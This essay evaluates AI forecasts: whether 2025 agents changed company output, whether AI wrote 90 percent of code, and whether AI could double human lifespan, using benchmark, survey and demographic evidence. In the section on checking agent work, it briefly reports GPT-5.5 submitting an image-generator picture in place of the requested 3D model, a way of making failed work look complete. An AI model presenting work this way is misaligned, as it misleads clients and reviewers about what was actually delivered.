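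Newer models did only slightly better before the deadline. Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked highest among models released in 2025 on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, completed nine projects, or 3.75 percent of the total.

The index is a harsher test than Altman's forecast requires. An agent gets no credit for nearly finishing a project, although a half-finished job can still save a freelancer hours. Agents did best at programming, but the index leaves out back-end software development because evaluators couldn't easily assess it on their web platform.

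The test is too easy in other respects, since it excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which most employees do every day. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores wouldn't mean agents could automate whole professions, since the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

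Models did much better on GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of tasks that many professions share. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as near human parity on GDPval tasks such as writing, web searches and administration. The two results are compatible because a model can write a decent memo and still fail to deliver floor plans that match a client's sketch. A company can also find the memos very useful without giving anyone's job to an agent.

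### What companies did with agents

Salesforce's support desk is probably the clearest case of agents joining a workforce in 2025. In July, CEO Marc Benioff said the company had cut its support costs by 17 percent by adding agents (Axios, *Marc Benioff*, 2025). Agents and people had each handled roughly 1.2 million conversations since October 2024. Salesforce wasn't expanding its support staff that year, but Benioff said it was "not radically reducing" it either.

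The numbers come from a company that sells the agents, and people probably get the harder conversations, so AI agents that handle half of the conversations may do less than half of the work. Still, handling half of a large company's support conversations is more than a pilot project.

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, only 27 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, or extending them beyond trials. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which reports that figure, also puts the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit at 37 percent, no higher than the year before. That share includes firms reporting even a small effect, from any kind of AI.

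In an August 2026 update of their research on American jobs, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement of workers by AI. However, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers. Companies may have given some beginners' work to AI, but an ordinary chatbot could do much of that work, so the gap isn't specific evidence about agents.

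A change in output is easiest to see in software. A study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. That is a material change if output means what companies ship, but not if it means what customers use.

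### The case that the forecast was partly met

Altman's defenders can point to programming. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs software, in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent that spring. By the end of the year, many professional programmers were giving these tools whole tasks instead of asking a chatbot for snippets. One developer commented on Newport's post that almost everything he did at work had changed within a few years.

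AI models improved rapidly on tests over the same months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that mostly involve software. It then estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, still more than four times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

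The fairest verdict on Altman's forecast is "partly met". Agents began doing real work in programming and customer support, which is enough to satisfy "the first AI agents". The forecast failed on the material change in the output of companies, because the good evidence for one covers only a few firms and one trade. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed, which is right if "companies" means companies in general. Weil's version did worse, since he had promised an assistant that could handle everyday paperwork and bookings.

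### Why succeeding half the time is not enough

METR estimates that Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 320 minutes. Suppose a project consists of four such tasks in a row, totaling only about 21 hours of human work, and each has to be right before the next can begin. The model's chance of finishing the project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. To finish it 90 percent of the time, an agent would need to succeed on each task 97.4 percent of the time.

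If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its chance of success on a task of any length is 0.5 raised to the power of the task's length divided by METR's figure.

| Length of the work | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 71% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 88% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 35% |
| 40 hours | Almost zero | 0.6% |

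By this estimate, Opus 4.5 could do only about 49 minutes of work at 90 percent reliability, and less than five minutes at 99 percent. Even 90 percent reliability would be too low for a bookkeeper, because it would mean getting one month's accounts in ten wrong.

An unreliable agent can still be worth using if a person can check its work quickly. Suppose a task would take a person five hours, and an agent gets it right half the time. If she needs one hour to check the result and does the task herself when it's wrong, she spends an average of 3.5 hours, 30 percent less than doing everything herself. If checking takes two and a half hours, she saves no time on average.

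This helps explain why agents spread first in programming, where developers can run automated tests that catch many mistakes within minutes. Other work takes longer to check. In one project on the index, a client wanted a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5, an AI model from 2026, submitted an attractive picture with a malformed 3D model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

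AI can't yet do the checking either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but companies that let one AI approve another's work could seriously overestimate how much of that work is acceptable.

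Chained steps don't explain all of the agents' failures. On the index, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken a professional longer. Models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, yet they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Because agents often failed at freelance projects for lack of a particular skill, the table above is a reasonable guide to long programming tasks but a poor one to freelance work as a whole.

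### What changed in 2026

Agents improved much faster in the ten months after the deadline than in the months before it. The scores below come from Scale Labs' rankings, and the last three were on its website in late October 2026.

| Model | Share of projects completed | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
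| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.92% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

Some of this gain came from the test setup rather than the models. When the Center for AI Safety tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft. It also raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. A company could use the same setup, so the gains are real, but a 2025 model would probably have scored higher with it too.

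A better score might not change what companies do. If Fable 5 spent up to the $150 limit on every project, each success would cost about $950, more than the $633 that the average project cost with a human. Most runs stay below the limit, and a sensible client would give an agent only the kinds of work it does well. But a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed has to pay for the failures too.

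Agents now pass close to half the tasks on other tests of professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best agent, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 percent. These tasks have verifiable outcomes, so they may be more like programming than much of the freelance work is.

Companies adopted agents more slowly than the agents improved. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent, but the share reporting any effect on profit had not risen. Smaller firms lag far behind. The share of US businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI at all rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August.

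Agentforce's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in spring 2026, according to the Miami Herald. That makes it a successful product, but the amount is only about 2 percent of the roughly $46 billion in revenue that Salesforce expects for the year. Freelancers are also still working in the market that supplied most of the index's projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work. It also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours, though both companies benefit from these conclusions.

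Agents that could do some real work arrived by Altman's deadline, but ten months after it, none could complete most freelance projects. At the 2026 pace, agents that can may not be many years away. The change Altman forecast in companies' output could take longer, since many more large firms are scaling agents but the number that see any effect on profit hasn't yet increased.

### Why 2025 disappointed

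Newport thinks the industry generalized too quickly from programming. Agents had become good at multi-step programming problems, but the skill mostly didn't carry over to other work. He describes ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for using websites on a person's behalf, spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate site. Gary Marcus told him that companies were building "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that language models would never deliver what had been promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "overpredictions" and thought "Decade of the Agent" was a better description than year of the agent.

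Newport concludes that nobody knows how to build the promised digital employees. Agents outside programming did fall well short, but he is too harsh in saying that none of what Altman and the others predicted happened. He treats Claude Code and Codex as achievements of "previous years", but both came out in 2025 and are the best evidence in Altman's favor.

Readers who commented on his post offered other explanations. One argued that programming agents are easier to build, because programming problems have more structure than booking flights or negotiating the price of a house, and easier to sell, because executives can use them to cut staff. Another compared agents to the digital technology of 2000, which brought companies little benefit until they redesigned their processes around it. This second explanation fits McKinsey's finding that the share of firms where AI affected profits was no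 larger than the year before. But it can't explain the results of the Remote Labor Index, where the best model of 2025 failed 96 percent of the projects even though no company's existing processes were holding it back.

Newport also wants people to stop reacting to predictions and respond only to what AI can already do. A third reader objected that giving up on predictions out of frustration with the bad ones is no more rigorous than believing them. The year's results support this objection. A manager who took Newport's advice in January 2026 would have planned for agents that could complete about one freelance project in 27, but by October the best agents could complete one in five.

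## AI writing 90 percent of code within six months

AI agents did more real work in programming than in any other field in 2025. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on March 10 of that year, "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." Both quotes are from the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

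His first deadline was therefore September 10, 2025, at the latest, and his second was March 10, 2026. The second forecast was weaker because he said only "may". As Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out, people often retell it as something he expected to happen. (Redwood is a nonprofit that works on AI safety.)

Amodei was answering a question about jobs, but he didn't say that programmers would lose theirs by either date. He said they would still have to decide what an app should do, settle its overall design, make it work with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. As long as AI was bad at these things, he expected it to make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks ("all those little islands") too, but gave no date.

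### Which code counts

Amodei didn't specify whether "the code" meant all the code in the world, the code at leading technology companies or the code at Anthropic. The share written by AI is likely to be unusually high at Anthropic, because its staff build the tools and have good reasons to try them on everything.

A grader also has to decide which lines to count. Programmers merge finished changes into a shared codebase, where colleagues can build on them and the company can use them in its products. They also write scripts they run once and throw away, for example to plot the results of an experiment. AI is very good at producing these quickly.

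Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month, and AI wrote 5,000 of them, or 50 percent. AI also writes 40,000 lines of throwaway scripts for the team that month. If the grader counts the scripts, AI wrote 45,000 of 50,000 lines, or 90 percent.

The table gives the main estimates. Google's come from McKenna (2024), *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, and from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*. Anthropic published its own in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The Microsoft and GitHub figures are from Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

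| Code counted | Date | Written by AI | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | Google |
| American Python functions on GitHub | End of 2024 | About 29% | Outside researchers |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| Code at Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% | Microsoft |
| New code at Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | Google |
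| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% | Google |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

Six of the eight figures come from the companies themselves and can't be checked by outsiders, and all three companies sell AI coding tools. When Google was claiming 30 percent, Fortune (2025) asked whether that meant lines the AI had suggested, lines programmers had saved or lines that had gone into products. Pichai's 75 percent covers code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which is clearer, but he doesn't explain how Google counts a suggestion that an engineer rewrites.

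The GitHub estimate is independent. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes how researchers trained a program to recognize AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million changes to open-source projects on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is developed. But the estimate covers one programming language and predates Amodei's forecast.

### The share in September 2025

Nobody seems to have measured AI's share of all code at the first deadline. Shortly afterward, the technology publication The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast, and it gave the forecast an F. Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI wrote about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production.

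A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but AI's overall share very probably fell short of 90 percent. If the GitHub estimate is roughly right, the share would have had to triple in about nine months to reach that level. Even Google, which had its own models and strong reasons to use them, was at only about 50 percent that autumn. The share may have been much closer to 90 percent for some kinds of code. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the AI company Julius, told The Information he wouldn't be surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90 percent of front-end code, the part of a website or app that users interact with.

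The best outside estimate for Anthropic came from Redwood Research about a month after the deadline. Redwood estimated that AI wrote around 50 percent of merged lines across the company, and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that ran once, AI's share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. These figures are informed guesses, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

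The forecast missed its deadline for all code, for code at leading companies and for merged code at Anthropic. It may have come true at Anthropic if throwaway scripts count, but few people in Amodei's audience would have understood him to mean that. AI Forecast Ledger also lists the forecast as missed.

The forecast was still much better than Musk's about driverless cars. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan in January 2026 that AI was writing 70 to 90 percent of the company's code. By May, Anthropic counted over 80 percent of its merged code as Claude's. That count is conservative because it misses some of Claude's work and the remainder includes lines that ordinary software generated. If Claude wrote 80 lines in every 100, people 10 and other software 10, then Claude wrote 89 percent of the lines not generated by other software. So Anthropic may have reached 90 percent by a reasonable count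 within a year of the deadline.

The failed prediction is also only modest evidence of overconfidence, because Redwood interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65 percent chance that the prediction would come true within six months.

AI wasn't writing essentially all code in March 2026 either, since Google was still at 75 percent a month later. Some individuals had reached that point, including Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said in January that he hadn't written any code for more than two months. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting it to look laughable, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that his only mistake was being "too facile".

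### Amodei's defense

In September 2025, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people thought his forecast had failed because "we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He had never predicted layoffs by that date, but a range that starts at 70 percent doesn't support a forecast of 90 percent.

Amodei went further in October, telling Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "on many teams", and added that it wasn't uniform. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported this as "most teams". Redwood thought the figure was true of only a minority of teams.

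Redwood blamed Amodei for the confusion more than it blamed the journalists. He had an incentive to make his forecast look correct, and he never clearly withdrew his "absolutely true" remark. His failure to admit that the forecast was wrong worried Redwood more than the aggressive forecast itself, partly because Anthropic has also forecast powerful AI by early 2027 and may be slow to admit it if that forecast is wrong too. Redwood also praised Amodei for making predictions that people could check, and asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and its method.

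Anthropic published a figure of over 80 percent the following June. It explained in a footnote that this figure covers only lines merged to production, whereas its leaders had included scripts and experimental code when they said 90 percent or more. This supports Redwood's view that the two sides had been counting different things.

By early 2026, Amodei was defending the forecast more modestly. "That happened, at least at some places," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, but he called it "a very weak criterion". He described much harder milestones beyond it. AI would write all the lines, then do 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then do all of today's tasks, and only after that would demand for engineers fall by 90 percent. This is a better defense than the one he gave Benioff, because he concedes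 that the forecast could have come true without AI replacing many programmers.

### Code written and work replaced

Redwood guessed that programmers at Anthropic would produce less than twice as much with AI, although AI writing 90 percent of the code might seem to imply a tenfold gain. A reader objected that programmers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the gain could be that small only if quality fell a lot. He would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

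But the gain can be small even if AI's code is excellent, because programmers also do other work. Suppose a programmer spends 40 percent of her week writing code. If AI does all of that instantly, each project takes her 60 percent as long, so she can finish about 1.7 times as many (1 ÷ 0.6).

AI also writes code that nobody would otherwise have written, which increases its share without replacing anyone's work. In a note on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considers the possibility that AI greatly speeds up writing low-stakes code worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. For example, a programmer who writes 1,000 lines a week might have AI add 9,000 more, each worth a tenth as much as one of hers. AI would then write 90 percent of the code, but she would still write as much as before, and the total value would be 1.9 times what it was.

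#### From lines of code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study cited earlier for the gap between coding activity and releases, provides the best evidence on how much of the extra code becomes software. It followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, using Microsoft's internal data to see when each one adopted an AI tool. It compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

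The tools came in three generations. The first completed lines as the programmer typed, the second wrote and edited code with the programmer, and the third could work on a whole task alone. The table shows their combined effect, where 1 means no change.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
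| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If these programmers still wrote as many lines themselves as before, AI wrote 94 percent of their code (16.3 of every 17.3 lines). Amodei's forecast would then have come true for them, but they would have released only 30 percent more software.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when to release it, and AI has sped up these steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that neither could.

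A simplified version of their model shows how restrictive that is. It has a single stage of production, in which code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent, because the C term shrinks to zero and human effort sets the limit. For output to grow further, people have to get faster at the remaining work or AI has to take it over.

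The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and slightly in Google's Play Store, but their total use hasn't grown. A growing share fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

The study isn't peer-reviewed, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could have benefited more. Programmers also chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have started using them just as they were getting busier. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched programmers on their earlier activity, and they found no sign that adopters' activity was already growing faster than that of others before they adopted the tools.

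#### How much faster programmers work

Other estimates also put the productivity gain far below the growth in code. The GitHub researchers found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for experienced ones, but hardly benefited. When AI's share of Google's code was 30 percent, Pichai estimated the productivity gain at about 10 percent, based on hours saved.

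The gains at Anthropic in 2026 were larger. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's simple economic models give about 2.3 to 2.9 times, or less if much of the new code is wordy or barely useful.

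People can badly misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 experiment that Demirer and colleagues cite, AI agents made experienced programmers 19 percent less productive. Patel reminded Amodei that those programmers had felt more productive. The tools have improved a lot since then, and Amodei replied that the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous. Yet he put the total speed-up from coding models at only "maybe" 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. The 5 percent estimate is for roughly the period when, by his account, AI began writing 90 percent of the code. Review has since become a bottleneck at Anthropic too, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

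## Doubling the human lifespan within ten years

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists what medicine might achieve within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, including reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a reduction of 95 percent or more in cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's and a doubling of the human lifespan. He warned that the list was "not based on any rigorous methodology" and would almost certainly be wrong in the details. The lifespan forecast runs well into the 2030s, unlike his six-month forecast about code, so nobody can grade it yet. Plenty of evidence already bears on it, however.

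He repeated the claim at Davos on January 23, 2025. Discussing what biologists might achieve in a century, he said, "I think a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025). If AI sped up that work, he said, "we may be able to get" there in five to ten years. He called this a guess and "not a very exact science".

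Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* reported that Anthropic's CEO claimed lifespans would double within five to ten years. That version leaves out the word "may". It also leaves out when the five to ten years begin, which changes the deadline by years.

### When the ten years start

The prediction's time limit runs from the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei's essay allowed two years for that and counted seven to twelve years in total to complete its list, so the deadline fell between October 2031 and October 2036. At Davos he said the "enabling technologies" were two or three years away, which moves the latest possible date to January 2038. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, which gives the same latest date. Shimabukuro (2026), an online commentary written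 with ChatGPT, gives the window as roughly 2028 to 2033, three years too early by the essay's count.

A forecast is hard to test when its deadline depends on another event. If powerful AI arrives in 2040, the deadline for doubling the human lifespan is 2050, and if it never arrives, the forecast can't be proven wrong. Graders can limit this problem by agreeing now on what would count as the arrival of powerful AI.

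Two more conditions must hold after the forecast period begins. AI must compress a century of biology into five to ten years, and that century of progress must be enough for human scientists to have doubled the lifespan without AI. Amodei's range for the compression is 50 to 100 years of progress, but the doubling needs the full 100. If each of the three conditions has a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

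### The case for a doubling

Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, and often years later than they could have. Biologists learned of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He infers that talent is the main shortage, and that millions of AI biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so the AI could pursue many at once.

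He doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because he accepts that nobody can hurry cells and animals. He is more hopeful about clinical trials. He argues that most of them are slow because most drugs barely work, and researchers need a huge study to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

On lifespan, he points to the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75, and says that doubling it again, to 150, would be "on trend". He concedes that slowing aging differs from preventing childhood deaths, but replies that smooth trends in anything complex come from adding up very different causes. This argument is better than it may sound, because a demographer in 1920 who counted only on cleaner water and the vaccines of the day would have missed antibiotics and heart drugs, and forecast far too small a rise.

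Animals provide some support too. Certain turtles live for 200 years, and Amodei says that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. The 2025 essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argues that the human maximum has not risen because doctors treat diseases one at a time and have never treated aging. But even the largest gain in rats, 50 percent, would extend an 80-year human life only to 120, and nobody has shown that a drug can do this in people.

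### Where the twentieth century's gains came from

Life expectancy is an average, so saving a baby raises it far more than saving an 80-year-old. Suppose that of every 100 people born, 40 die as infants and 60 live to 67. Their life expectancy is about 40. If the infants survive and also live to 67, life expectancy rises to 67, though still nobody lives past that age. Much of the twentieth century's gain came from preventing early deaths, and rich countries can't repeat it because they have few left to prevent.

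The aging researcher William Mair points out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that average life expectancy rose in the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019, while maximum lifespan stayed the same.

Amodei's trend also depends on doubling life expectancy again instead of adding the same number of years. Going from 40 to 75 is a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would make 110, well short of 150. Steady addition fits the historical record better. For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years a decade, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Another well-known series, which tracks women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time, shows a gain of three months a year for 160 years. These rates add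 25 to 30 years in a century.

#### Slowing gains since 1990

Even those rates now look optimistic. In a 2024 study in Nature Aging, S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain and the United States. Gains in life expectancy slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of only six and a half years over the period, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. At that pace, it would rise by about 22 years in a century.

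Few people born recently can expect to reach 100, let alone 150. Olshansky and his colleagues estimated that in Hong Kong, which has the world's longest-lived population, 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 will reach 100. They also calculated that with radical life extension in Japan, about one woman in five would have lived past 120 and 6 percent would have lived to 150.

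Olshansky has an unusually good record as a forecaster. In 1990 he wrote that average life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85, met widespread disagreement, and checked his forecast 34 years later. But that forecast was about medicine that treats one disease after another. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks treatments for aging itself could break through it. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone will find such treatments soon.

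Some of the slowdown may have causes other than a biological limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. Between the 1990s and 2018–2019, the average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days to 55 for men and from 72 days to 35 for women. The slowdown was much sharper in regions with the lowest life expectancy and was closely linked to deaths between ages 55 and 74, many of which better health care could presumably prevent.

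Bonnet and colleagues call the gains in life expectancy in the leading regions remarkably stable, which is a little generous. In the top tenth of regions, women's yearly gain fell from 60 days in the 1990s to 44 in the 2010s, and men's fell from 90 to 77. The continued gains are good evidence that life expectancy can keep rising, but at 77 days a year, adding 80 years would take almost four centuries.

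### How far death rates would have to fall

An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern the actuary Benjamin Gompertz first described in 1825. If medicine halved that risk at every age, an 88-year-old would be as safe as an 80-year-old is today, and people would live about eight years longer. Adding 80 years would take ten halvings, reducing the risk at every age to 1/1,024 of today's level.

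| Cut in death rates at every age | Years added to life |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 95% | 35 |
| 99% | 53 |
| 99.9% | 80 |

Amodei thinks medicine could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent. If it did the same for every other cause of death, including accidents, life expectancy would rise from about 80 to only 115. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age, eliminating it alone would add only a little over three years, because people who would have died of cancer would soon die of something else.

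Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, the 95 percent cut would take 148 years.

These calculations assume that the risk of death keeps doubling at the same rate at every age, even those nobody has reached, and that treatment lowers it by the same proportion for everyone. Some demographers think death rates level off after about 105, in which case a smaller cut would be enough. Amodei's figure of 150 is slightly short of a full doubling from 80 and would require a cut of about 430-fold.

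#### If a treatment slowed aging

A treatment for aging could avoid the need for a thousandfold cut in the risk of death by making that risk climb more slowly. If the risk doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, a person would go through five doublings by age 80 instead of ten, and a typical lifespan would rise from 80 to about 144. It would fall short of 160 because people would also spend twice as long at each level of risk. This is why Amodei and Olshansky both care so much about aging, and it is the best reason not to call a doubled lifespan impossible.

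That calculation assumes treatment from birth. Suppose half of today's 60-year-olds will live to 84 without treatment. If they start the same treatment at 60, half will live to about 95, a gain of 11 years instead of 64, because slowing aging doesn't undo the aging that has already happened. Doubling the lifespan of people who are already old would require reversing aging, which is much harder.

### Judging the forecast before its deadline

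Nobody could observe a doubling of the human lifespan within ten years, however good the medicine. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* notes that the oldest verified person, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122. Someone who is 90 when a treatment arrives in 2036 won't turn 150 until 2096. Amodei concedes in a footnote that medicine might double the lifespan within the five to ten years he predicts without anyone knowing it yet.

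Official life expectancy could rise sooner, because statisticians usually calculate it from a single year's death rates, as if a newborn would face those rates throughout life. If medicine cut every death rate a thousandfold in 2035, the cut would appear in the following year's statistics. For example, if 5 percent of 80-year-olds died each year before the cut, about one in 20,000 would die each year after it.

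A treatment that slowed aging would be much harder to detect. If the risk of death doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, the death rate among treated people would be only 4 percent lower than among untreated people of the same age after one year, and 29 percent lower after eight. Researchers would need a very large or very long trial. Amodei's answer is a reliable biomarker of aging, a measurement that shows within months whether a drug is slowing the process and that a drug can improve only if it also helps the patient. He guesses that this is the most important missing tool, so a biomarker that regulators accept would be one of the best early signs that he is right.

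Death rates above 80 are another sign to watch. Ten halvings in ten years would require these rates to halve every year. By the same rule, the gain of six and a half years between 1990 and 2019 is about 0.8 of a halving in 29 years. Progress could come late, but if these death rates are still falling at their usual pace three years after powerful AI arrives, all ten halvings will have to happen in the remaining seven.

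A grader can also track how long drugs take to reach patients. Clinical trials now last nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI, so a drug on that schedule has to enter trials by mid-2030 to finish by January 2038. Amodei thinks the whole process could take about a year for drugs that work very well. Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if AI has designed an excellent drug, researchers still have to recruit patients and follow them over time.

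AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes FDA figures showing that about 70 percent of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33 percent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass the third, so 6 or 7 percent pass all three. If AI made every candidate succeed, companies would get about 15 times as many drugs from the same number of attempts, but the average trial might take just as long. Amodei is right that a large effect needs a smaller and shorter study, but a treatment for aging may take decades to have a large effect.

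The forecast is still open, but a doubling by 2038 is very unlikely even if powerful AI arrives in 2027. Within about a decade, someone would have to discover a treatment that reverses aging or drastically slows it, test it, and get it to most people. Amodei's forecasts for infectious disease and cancer are much more plausible, and easier to grade, because cases and deaths would fall within a few years of a cure.

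### AI-designed drugs and the end of disease

The nearest dated milestones come from Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also runs the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs. In 2025 he said Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*.

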